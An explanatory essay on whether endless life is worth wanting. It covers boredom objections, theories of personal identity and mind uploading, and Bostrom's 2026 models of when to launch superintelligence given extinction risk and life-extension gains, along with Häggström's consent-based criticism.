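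Vinge and Williams agree that a fixed mind would find endless life tedious. Vinge concluded that people who want to live for ever must change, but Williams thought that change would not rescue them. Anyone who uses Williams's account of boredom to argue that a worthwhile endless life requires a changed mind must therefore also answer his argument against change. If he is right about both, endless life is not worth having even with growth, so there is no worthwhile endless life for growth to make possible. The most promising reply is that a person's capacities could grow while their character stayed the same. For example, a musician whose hearing and understanding kept improving for a thousand years might love music throughout.

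The American philosopher John Martin Fischer denied that repetition has to be tedious. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer argued in 1994 that Williams had noticed only self-exhausting pleasures, which people do not want again once they have had them, such as climbing a mountain to prove that one can. Other pleasures are repeatable if people space them out sensibly, and candidates include music, food, sex and the company of friends. Someone with 365 pleasures, each of which stays fresh if enjoyed once a year, could have a different one every day for ever. On this view, an endless life could be a kind of tape loop and still be worth living if the loop were good enough. No one has lived long enough to find out whether any pleasure would survive ten thousand annual repetitions.

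Some desires may have no end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works, and adds the desires for love, friendship and self-improvement. *Singular Immortality*, an essay that sides with Fischer, also proposes a life of intellectual inquiry. The examples of inquiry and self-improvement give Vinge some support, however. A scientist with a fixed mind might eventually be left with only problems she can never solve, and she would then need a greater mind to continue. Endless self-improvement also seems to require a mind that can keep improving. Friendship is a better example for Fischer, since people with ordinary minds keep making new friends.

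1000-Word Philosophy's article also suggests that immortals might recycle their desires, because they would eventually forget having satisfied them. Forgetting would then be a cure for boredom rather than a drawback of endless life. A listener who has lost all memory of a symphony hears it as if for the first time, so the repetition cannot bore them. In the necessity argument, repetition and forgetting are separate ways for a long life to go wrong, but each may remove much of what is bad about the other. Vinge could answer that a person who rediscovers the same symphony every 500 years is living on a tape loop without noticing. But that is a defect only if a good life has to progress, which many people who enjoy the return of spring would deny.

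Another reply to Williams distinguishes kinds of boredom. In "Immortality Without Boredom" (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa separate situational boredom, caused by a particular dull activity, from habitual boredom, a lasting failure to take interest in anything. Williams needs immortals to suffer habitual boredom, but repetition mainly explains the situational kind, which a person can cure by doing something else. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin likewise argue that immortality need not bring boredom, on several understandings of both words. They also distinguish self-focused desires, such as wanting to taste a warm biscuit, from other-focused ones, such as wanting one's child to enjoy it. Elina seems to have run out of self-focused desires, but desires for the good of others are harder to exhaust while there are new people to care about.

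Gorman, whose reading of Williams is meant to avoid the usual objections, is more cautious. On this reading, people with certain special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This warning matters much less to someone who can stop living when they have had enough, as Elina did, because they need not bet in advance.

Boredom does not seem to build up by old age, which is as far as the evidence about real people goes. Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which life satisfaction rose slightly from people's twenties to their eighties. In another study, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in their present state for a shorter life in excellent health, and a further 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Fear of death may have influenced those answers, as Bostrom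 allows it might in general, and people who had lost interest in life may have died earlier. Contentment at 90 also does not show what someone would feel at 342. Still, the studies count against the idea that most people have nearly used up their reasons for living by the time they die.

### Death as the source of value

Other philosophers object to endless life for reasons unrelated to the size of the mind. Tsuruta writes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that most contributors to the debate since Williams have held that an immortal life would not be a human life, because human life is finite by nature. Tsuruta rejects that view. Its defenders include Leon Kass, the bioethicist who debated Sinclair. In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), Kass argued that people are engaged and serious because they know their time is limited, and that courage and nobility depend on mortality, since someone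 who cannot die cannot risk or give up their life for anything.

Samuel Scheffler similarly argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that an immortal would not value things as we do. In his view, people find out what they care about by choosing how to spend a limited time, and an immortal would never have to give anything up for good. He added that our ideas of danger, loss and security, and our sense of life as a sequence of stages, depend on being vulnerable to death.

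If Kass and Scheffler are right, growth could not make endless life good. A mind a million times greater than ours would still have unlimited time, so it would still lack whatever value depends on a limit. Their position is therefore a rival to the necessity argument, although on both views an unchanged person could not have a good endless life.

There are good replies to both arguments. Much of the scarcity in a life comes from things other than one's own death. A child is five for only one year, an old friend may move away, and only one person can be first to prove a theorem, so an immortal parent or mathematician would still have to choose. Scheffler is still partly right, because an immortal who chose medicine over music could take up music later. But even if scarcity makes each hour more precious, fewer hours are not necessarily better, just as a drought makes people value water more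 without making them better off.

Jernberg, who hosts the philosophy podcast Mortality Matters, argues that requiring an immortal life to be recognisably human amounts to requiring our future selves to resemble our present ones, which he considers an objectionable prejudice against change. He concedes that an immortal life, even one well worth living, would lack many of the goods that mortals enjoy.

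Ageless people would keep most of what Kass wants to protect, because they could still die. Consider a firefighter who enters a burning building at a 0.1% risk of death. If she has 25 years left to live, she loses about nine days on average. If she is ageless and can expect 1,400 years, she loses almost a year and a half. She would risk more by acting bravely than she does now, and she might also risk more on every car journey. Kass could object that such a distant limit would not concentrate anyone's mind, but he would then have to explain why a limit at 80 concentrates it so much better than one at 160.

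### What growth is a condition of

Even if the necessity argument overcomes all of this, it shows only that a good endless life requires transformation, which is a weaker claim than that the two are identical. It implies that an untransformed person has no chance of such a life, but leaves open how likely a transformed person is to have one. If that chance were, say, one in a hundred, doubling the probability of transformation from 30% to 60% would raise the probability of a good endless life only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

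The argument is also about endless lives and has little bearing on lives of 150 or 300 years. At Landauer's rate, 300 years of memories take up about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ bits, one part in 37,000 of the synaptic limit. The only combination in the table that fills the brain within 300 years is ten bits a second with one part in 10,000 usable. Ambition would probably last as well. Bostrom says he can easily think of exciting projects that would take him many hundreds of years, and in his introduction to transhumanism he observes that seventy years are often too few to finish even one major project. The best-known example on the other side is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play in which nobody else shares her condition. Her situation is quite different from life in a society where friends, spouses and colleagues all lived to 300.

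Even people who did not age would rarely live long enough to test Vinge's claim. At a constant 0.07% risk of death each year, only about one person in eight would reach the age of 3,000, and most of the others would die with minds no larger than people have today.

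## Whether a radically changed person survives the change

Vinge thought endless life required growth, but in his 1995 interview with Kelly he admitted that someone who became twice the person they are now might no longer be the same person. Someone a million or a billion times bigger would resemble their present self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg, which Vinge said was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly thought it sounded like birth. Vinge granted this but said it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly, and Kelly asked whether a zygote dies to become him.

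Vinge answered by comparing a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye so dark that it looks black. As the person grows, the dye goes into a bathtub, where the water is still quite blue. A few million years later the bathwater goes into a swimming pool, which shows a trace of colour. Towards the end of time, it is like pouring the thimble into the Atlantic Ocean.

If the original person does not survive the change, radical transformation and immortality conflict, because the being that enjoys the endless life is not the person who wanted it. Kelly's reply is a good one, since few people think of a zygote's growth as its death. But unlike a zygote, an adult considering becoming a billion times bigger has many memories and wishes that the change could wipe out.

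Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "same person". Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, separates qualitative identity, being exactly alike, from numerical identity, being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. People who say a friend is not the same person since his accident do not mean that he died in it. Vinge's comparison with the zygote is about resemblance, whereas a person who fears death wants to know whether anyone alive afterwards will be them.

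How much change a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is, so resemblance alone can't show whether a person has survived a radical change. A caterpillar looks nothing like the butterfly it becomes, yet they are the same insect. If an artist paints over a self-portrait until it shows his father, the two pictures may look much more alike than the caterpillar and the butterfly, but Parfit thinks the artist has destroyed the first picture. Any answer to Vinge therefore needs a theory of what people are.

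### Three theories and four cases

Theories of personal identity try to explain what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. They are easiest to compare by applying them to particular cases. The last three cases come from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Mind Uploading* (2014) treats them as three ways of moving a mind into a computer.

- *Gradual enhancement*: over several decades, implants enlarge a woman's memory and reasoning. She changes little in any one year but ends up with a mind far beyond any present human's.
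- *Neuron replacement*: tiny robots enter her brain. Each one attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place, until no biological neurons are left.
- *Destructive uploading*: technicians freeze her brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and their connections, and run the result on a computer. The process destroys the brain.
- *Copying*: a scanner records her brain without harming it, and a computer runs the copy while she walks out of the clinic.

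According to the biological theory, a person is an organism and lasts as long as that organism does. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Eric Olson, notes in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that people seem to be material things, since we can see and touch them, and that what we see in a mirror is an animal. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as animals do, but not all at once, so nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph. A brain scan likewise leaves the animal behind, whether or not the scan kills it.

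On this theory, a person could survive great mental change but not a move to a computer. An organism that was once a microscopic embryo can become a professor, so it could presumably also acquire a vastly larger mind, provided that the same living body persisted.

According to the psychological theory of survival, someone later is the same person if their memories, intentions and character descend from the earlier person's through an overlapping chain that has not split in two. Parfit's most famous case is a journey to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell while destroying the traveller's body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter. If such a chain is enough for survival, even when a machine produces it, the traveller survives the journey.

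Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, because the matter in his body keeps changing while its organisation persists. Moravec, in *Mind Children*, called this view "pattern-identity" and contrasted it with the belief that a person is a particular body. According to *Immortality through AI* (Faruque, 2026), Kurzweil concluded from this view in 1999 that people would move their "mind files" from one computer to the next, as they now move documents, and would only have to remember to make frequent backups.

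| Case | Person as organism (Olson) | Person as unbranched psychological chain (Parfit) | Person as pattern (strict version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Survives while the body lives | Survives if each stage is closely connected to the next | Survives while enough of the pattern lasts |
| Neuron replacement | The animal may live on, but cannot move into a computer | Survives | Survives |
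| Destructive uploading | Dies | Survives | Survives |
| Copying | The woman survives and the copy is somebody new | Strictly, neither is the original | Both are the same person |

Only gradual enhancement allows survival on all three theories. Kurzweil's last bridge, the backup of the mind, depends on destructive uploading or something like it, and the theories differ on whether a person survives that. Philosophers also disagree. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory and 17% towards a biological one. On teletransportation, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

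### The trouble with copies

Suppose a scanner copies a man called Dave into a computer without harming him. Chalmers calls the man with the original body BioDave and the copy DigiDave. Most people would say that Dave's house and marriage belong to BioDave, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave. Destructive uploading would then kill Dave and leave a replica.

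One answer is that people survive as whoever continues them most closely. Dave would survive as BioDave if BioDave exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. The drawback is that DigiDave's identity then depends on what happens to a different body, perhaps in another city.

Olson imagines technicians loading the same scan of a person into two computers. The two resulting people have equal claims to be the original, but they cannot both be her, because they would then be the same person as each other, and they plainly aren't. Parfit's condition that the chain must not split avoids the contradiction, but Olson thinks the result is absurd. For all anyone knows, he writes, Martians could be scanning his brain now and running the copy. Under Parfit's condition, he would then cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person would finish the sentence.

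In his other case, the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death and wants a replica to answer its questions, because interrogating the real man would be cruel. The Austrian society wants the real man, to attract tourists. Both societies would load the same information into the same kind of computer, so if uploading brings a person back, the British society has no way to get only a replica.

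The pattern theory avoids both problems but has difficulties of its own. Two uploads of one person would be the same person in the way that two copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book, and every replica of Wittgenstein would be Wittgenstein. But Olson points out that a pattern in this sense never changes. When people rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, while the square pattern does not become circular. People fall asleep, wake up and change their minds, so they cannot be patterns, though each may be an instance of one. This is a strong objection, and it bears directly on Vinge's worry.

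If a person were a fixed pattern, any growth would replace them with someone else. Kurzweil wants minds to expand millions-fold, so he must mean a pattern that can change and still be the same pattern. To explain how that is possible, he needs something like Parfit's chain.

The dispute also affects how much backup copies reduce the risk of death. If a restored copy is the same person, three copies can cut the chance of dying to one in billions a year. If the biological theory is true, a person with a thousand copies still has a healthy young adult's 0.07% yearly risk of dying, because the copies are other people who remember being them.

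### Replacing the brain slowly

Chalmers gives a simple argument for optimism about survival. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then Dave is still the same person after 100 months, when he has no biological brain left. Anyone who says that he died must say when. If the surgeons instead replace one neuron at a time, anyone who says that he died must accept that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

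One could reply that survival comes in degrees, so the process kills Dave gradually, just as plucking single hairs gradually makes a man bald. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so this reply might mean that ordinary life is gradually killing us too. He then argues that if Dave survives replacement over a hundred months, he should also survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and that it is not obvious why instant replacement, which is destructive uploading, should be different.

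The argument assumes that silicon circuits can be conscious, which biological theorists of consciousness deny. Chalmers defends the assumption with the same replacement procedure. If consciousness vanished during the replacement, it would either vanish suddenly, with the loss of one tiny part, or fade. Since the new parts behave exactly like the old ones, a person whose experience had half faded would still insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe.

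These two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, and Chalmers does not claim to know which is wrong. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate to undergo the procedure. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

The philosopher Clas Weber accepts gradual uploading and rejects the sudden kind, a position Olson doubted anybody would hold. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* replies to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argued that speed cannot matter. Robots that replaced 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days to replace a whole human brain. There are endless speeds between that and instant replacement, and Wiley and Koene think it arbitrary to pick one above which the person dies.

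Weber answers that speed matters for ordinary things. A tree that loses its leaves and grows new ones is the same tree, but if something replaced every cell at once, it would be a new tree. He argues that speed matters because a lasting thing causes its own later states. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain that produces its own next state. In a sudden replacement, the machinery produces nearly all of the next state, with very little contribution from the old brain. For the same reason, nobody could bring back a Michelangelo statue that had crumbled to dust, even by putting every grain back in place.

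This explains why the two extremes differ, but the old brain's share of the work shrinks smoothly as the speed rises. Weber therefore seems to need either a threshold or survival by degrees, both of which Wiley and Koene reject, though survival may in fact come in degrees.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who once called herself a transhumanist, is more pessimistic. Edwards's *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature* reports that she told a recent festival debate, "You'd kill yourself and produce a copy." She dismissed the promise of digital immortality as marketing presented as metaphysics. She has also doubted that gradual replacement helps, arguing that it raises the same problems as sudden replacement.

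### Betting on an upload

In *Humanity's End*, Agar used this uncertainty to argue against uploading. He called the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Uploading gives a person a faster and more durable mind if Searle is wrong, but kills them if he is right. Anyone who refuses stays alive, and by the time engineers can upload people, doctors will probably be able to extend biological lives greatly as well. Agar concluded that the possible gain is too small to justify the risk.

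The size of the gain depends on what a person values. Suppose that a repaired body offers 1,400 years of life and an upload with several copies offers a million. Someone who cared only about the expected number of years should upload if the chance of surviving the process is above 0.14%. Few people would upload at those odds, presumably because they care much more about the next century than about one in the far future.

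Waiting for evidence would not help much either. In Parfit's story, the nervous traveller takes comfort from his wife, who has often used the teletransporter and is perfectly well. But a replica would remember stepping into the machine, so it would say the same whether or not the original had died. Successful uploads would likewise all report that they had survived. Chalmers expects the testimony of friends and relatives who had uploaded to convince most people, and he may be right, but that testimony would fit either theory.

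As of late 2026, nobody was close to uploading a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and other researchers used it to simulate some of the circuits for feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing 523 million synapses. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer. That model represented a typical mouse, so it held no particular animal's memories. An upload would need the wiring and condition of one person's brain, which has about 200,000 times as many synapses as the MICrONS sample.

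### A long life without any upload

People who merely stay healthy for centuries face a milder form of the same problem. A psychological connection is a memory, intention, belief or trait that carries over from one time to another. If a person loses 2% of their remaining connections to today each year, the share left after t years is 0.98ᵗ.

| Years from now | Connections to today that remain |
|---|---|
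| 10 | 82% |
| 34 | 50% |
| 60 | 30% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.2% |
| 1,400 | About one in two trillion |

Even someone with a billion connections could expect to lose the last one after roughly 1,000 years. The 2% figure is invented, and a constant rate probably overstates the loss, since people rarely lose their native language or basic temperament. But nobody knows whether those would last 1,400 years.

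Walter Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argued that a lifespan much longer than today's would severely weaken the links between a person's past and future states of mind, and he considered this a reason not to extend life. These links are the basis of identity and of prudential concern, the special interest that people take in their own future.

Overlapping chains of psychological connections can preserve identity through radical change. Parfit (1973) distinguished connectedness, which has degrees, from continuity, which does not. He compared them to family relations, in which a cousin is a closer relative than a fourth cousin but both are relatives. In his later book, Parfit counts two stages of a life as strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as normally hold from one day to the next. If 2% of the remaining connections are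 lost each year, a woman of 20 is strongly connected to herself at 54, and the woman of 54 to herself at 88. Forty-two such steps cover about 1,400 years. The woman at the end may remember nothing of the one at the beginning, but she is the same person because each stage is strongly connected to the next.

Glannon's argument suggests that people's prudential concern for each future year should be proportional to the connections that will remain. If so, a 40-year-old with 40 years to live has the equivalent of about 27 years of full concern ahead of her. She has about 48 if she stops ageing and keeps the death risk of a young adult, and 49.5 if she can never die. Glannon's premise therefore gives no reason to refuse a longer life, since the extra years still count for something and agelessness nearly doubles the total. But it makes immortality almost worthless as an addition to agelessness.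 It also strengthens Agar's wager, because someone who reasoned this way would give up an ageless body for an immortal upload only if the chance of surviving the upload were above about 97%.

The bioethicist John Harris rejected the premise. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, said that he would happily "sample a few million years and see how it goes". In a lecture from the same year, *Intimations of Immortality*, Harris (2002) supposes that the biblical Methuselah lives as three successive selves, A, B and C, and that C remembers nothing of A. He argues that it is rational for A to want to become B, who will remember being A, and for B to want to become C. A can also look forward to being someone who looks forward to C. Harris adds that people care a great deal about their children and grandchildren, who are certainly different people.

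Harris is right that such a life could be worth wanting. But in making the comparison with grandchildren, Harris concedes the main point to Vinge and accepts that personal survival is not what is at stake in such a case. A succession of selves who care about one another is more like a happy family than one immortal person. Harris's remarks about memory better support the claim that the person survives. Photographs, videos and old friends could remind Methuselah of his early life, and people who remember nothing before the age of five do not conclude that their bodies are five years older than they are.

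Max More defended continuity more directly in *The Diachronic Self*, his 1995 doctoral thesis, which he posted on his blog in 2014. He accepts most of Parfit's theory but argues that philosophers have given too much weight to memory and too little to values, projects and dispositions. He also thinks Parfit overemphasizes connectedness when asking how much people should care about their futures. In the third chapter, he argues that this concern may rationally exceed the connections that remain, and that losses matter less when they bring people closer to their ideal selves. For example, a shy man who becomes brave loses a lifelong trait, but the loss matters less if he had long wanted to be brave.

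This is the best defence of radical transformation as a way of surviving, because it explains why growth can feel like fulfilment. It works less well over thousands of years because ideals change too, so a person might welcome each change and still become someone their original self would have hated.

### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit drew the more startling conclusion that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. In a variant of his story, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days while his replica lives on Mars for forty years. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. The traveller finds this only slightly consoling, which Parfit argues is a mistake.

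Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains the argument that if one upload is as good as survival, making a second cannot turn that success into a failure. Yet after two uploads, nobody is identical to the original. Identity therefore cannot be what matters, and people should care instead about their psychological connections to the uploads, though less than they usually care about staying alive.

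Weir uses Parfit's argument against transhumanists. They want to become posthuman so that they will personally escape death, a motive that makes sense only if identity is a deep fact that matters a great deal. Yet they believe they would survive uploading because identity consists of nothing more than patterns and continuities. If Parfit is right, anyone who accepts that belief has lost the usual reason for wanting to upload. Weir considers the reply that people who learn what identity consists of should start valuing that instead. Weir answers that someone who prized amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness, and then learned that it was ordinary violet quartz, could reasonably stop prizing it.

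The dilemma is serious for people who want to upload, but it applies to everyone else too. If identity is nothing but continuity, then so is anyone's survival from one week to the next, yet most of Parfit's readers still try to stay alive. More denies that Parfit's theory makes life less deep or death less significant. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, thinks that the transhumanist movement, to which he belongs, has yet to face what neuroscience implies about the lack of a lasting self.

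Weir also concludes that people who value the continuities have a reason to choose enhancements that preserve as many of them as possible, and so to change less. This is good advice for anyone who wants both to grow and to survive.

A mind that grew a billionfold and forgot nothing would keep every psychological connection to its earlier self. The earlier self would become a tiny share of the whole, like a gram of indigo dissolved in the Atlantic, but none of it would be lost. Parfit's criterion counts the number of connections, not their share of the whole, so by that criterion the mind would still be the same person. People whose brains never grew would lose connections, because an unchanged brain has to forget.

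Dilution does threaten a memory's influence. A memory of a first love that makes up a billionth of a mind may be perfectly preserved yet never affect what the mind wants or does. If More is right that values and projects matter more than memories, Vinge's giant could remember Kevin Kelly in every detail and still not be him. Chalmers thinks that a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. On this view, the speed of growth matters more than its final extent, so a singularity may threaten survival because it is fast by definition.

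## Life extension as a reason to build superintelligence soon

Kurzweil plans to stay alive until the machines arrive. A newer argument is that people are dying while they wait, so perhaps the machines should arrive sooner. Its most developed version is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that Bostrom published in February 2026. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already discussed whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligent machines.

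Bostrom limits the paper's scope in two ways, both named in its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. "Mundane" excludes matters such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds. "Existing people" means that he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not be born, depending on what we do now. Bostrom is best known for work that takes the impersonal view, including a 2003 argument that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely.

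Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up to near-certain death within months. Surgery concentrates a large risk in a single day and offers many healthy years to those who survive it. He argues that humanity is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day. Writers who oppose building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks this is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home healthy. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally claim that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

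The reply depends on the difference between a species dying out and its members dying. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, but their children and grandchildren will replace them, whereas nobody would be left to do so if superintelligence killed everyone. On a person-affecting view this difference does not matter in itself, and most of the dispute about the paper is over whether it should.

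### The simplest model

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

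(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant risk m, a person can expect to live 1/m more years, so the total value of the remaining life is q0/m0 if nobody launches and (1 − x) · q1/m1 if somebody does. Launching gives the larger total when

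x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the formula again gives a threshold of 97.1%. If later years are twice as good as present ones, the threshold rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence would add only 20 years, because ageing turned out to be much harder to treat, the threshold at equal quality is 33%.

The 1,400 years are therefore an assumption of the model, and the high threshold is a result of it. Press coverage has confused the assumption with the result. Diário do Centro do Mundo's *IA pode ampliar vida humana para 1.400 anos, diz pesquisador de Oxford* (2026) translates as "AI can extend human life to 1,400 years, says Oxford researcher", and its summary presents that age as a maximum, although it is an average in the model.

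Bostrom also counts all 1,400 years as belonging to the person who takes the risk. If people change so much over the centuries that only the first 200 of those years are theirs, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/200, or 80%. Bostrom does not make this calculation, and allowing for accidents during the 200 years lowers the result to about 79%. Someone whose concern for their own future fades by 2% a year, as it might on Glannon's argument about prudential concern, would have a threshold of about 54%. These are still very high risks, but they are well below 97%.

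### How long to wait

The simple model compares launching today with never launching. In practice people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. Let p0 be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose that safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p0·e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining life is then

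E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best moment to launch is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

If the risk today is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, t* is about eight months. A year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to about 82%. But each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, which would lower their chance of reaching a successful launch by about two percentage points. Once the gain and the loss balance, further waiting shortens the average life. At this rate of research, they balance when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started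 at 20% or at 80%.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future. The table gives some of the waiting times he finds best, first for people who value all years equally and then for people who value each year 3% less than the one before.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None / none | None / never launch | None / never launch |
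| 1% | None / none | None / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it finishes quickly, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting matters most when research is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and a life of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold in the simple model falls from 97% to about 44%.

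Bostrom adds that people should launch earlier if life after a successful launch is twice as good, and later if they value each extra year less the more years they already have. He notes that most people seem to value years that way, since few would take a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. With 50% initial risk, 10% yearly progress and 3% discounting, doubling the quality of later life shortens the wait from 11.3 years to 6.7, and the declining value of extra years lengthens it again to 8.4.

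The results change more when Bostrom drops the assumption that safety progress is steady. He expects progress to be fastest just after researchers have a working system to study directly, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, such a system is five years away by default, the risk today is 50%, and the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If people could also speed up the earlier stage, the best policy would be to build the system at once and still pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, people use safety tests during the pause to decide whether to launch or keep working, so the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date.

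Bostrom warns that none of this implies any particular policy. In the models, one decision-maker sets the date, which nobody can do in reality. He lists many ways a pause might go wrong, such as coming too early and discrediting later ones, moving research to less careful countries or military programmes, or becoming a permanent ban. He thinks a pause works best when the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because the pause then ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the present lead is only a few months.

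### An argument about medicine

Bostrom's argument relies on rejuvenation medicine alone, not on radical transformation, and he says that he does not need mind uploading. Superintelligence might also enlarge human minds or build successors to them, but the years gained would be the same if it did neither. Transformation and long life are therefore linked here only because superintelligence could bring about both. The argument promises agelessness, not immortality.

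In the formula, if quality of life stays the same, the case for launching comes entirely from the gap between m0 and m1. If doctors learned to stop ageing without superintelligence, m0 would equal m1 and the acceptable risk would be zero.

Bostrom concedes that a long delay might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Superintelligence could then be launched in 50 years, when the technology was much safer, and most people now alive could expect to be there. Their risk of dying during the wait would be no higher than the risk over ten years now. His timing formula gives a similar result. If launching today carries a 20% risk and that risk falls by 10% a year, cutting the death rate (m0) to a tenth of its present value lengthens the best wait from eight months to almost 24 years, and the risk at launch falls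 from about 19% to under 2%.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models the effect is smaller. Even if death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause would lengthen only moderately, because those models assume that most safety progress comes early and give less weight to distant years. People with a lower discount rate would wait much longer if the risk was still high. Bostrom thinks effective treatments for ageing are more likely to arrive before superintelligence if superintelligence is decades away.

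Critics on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper complained that he never estimates how likely it is that ageing will be slowed without superintelligence, although he models safety progress in detail. The complaint is good because this probability could change the answer more than most of the quantities he does vary. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to pause late if at all. Others pointed out that cryonics offers a similar gamble that puts nobody else at risk. He agreed that present methods may already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up.

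### Whose risk it is

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursued what people want, would probably extend life a great deal. But he objects to Bostrom using this to justify risking human extinction. Häggström expects that the average person would think it crazy to accept a 20% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom counts how well people's lives go but largely ignores what they want, and many of them want humanity to continue. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk, and he points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

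The comparison with surgery is weak because a heart patient consents to the operation and risks only their own life, while launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, including those of children, who have more to lose. At a 3% discount rate, an 80-year-old with about nine years left would gain from a launch if the risk was below about 76%, but a ten-year-old with 70 years left would gain only if it was below about 10%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He argues that if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best date for everyone moves earlier too. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached seventy has had a full life and gains little from more, because he thinks people hold it mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age.

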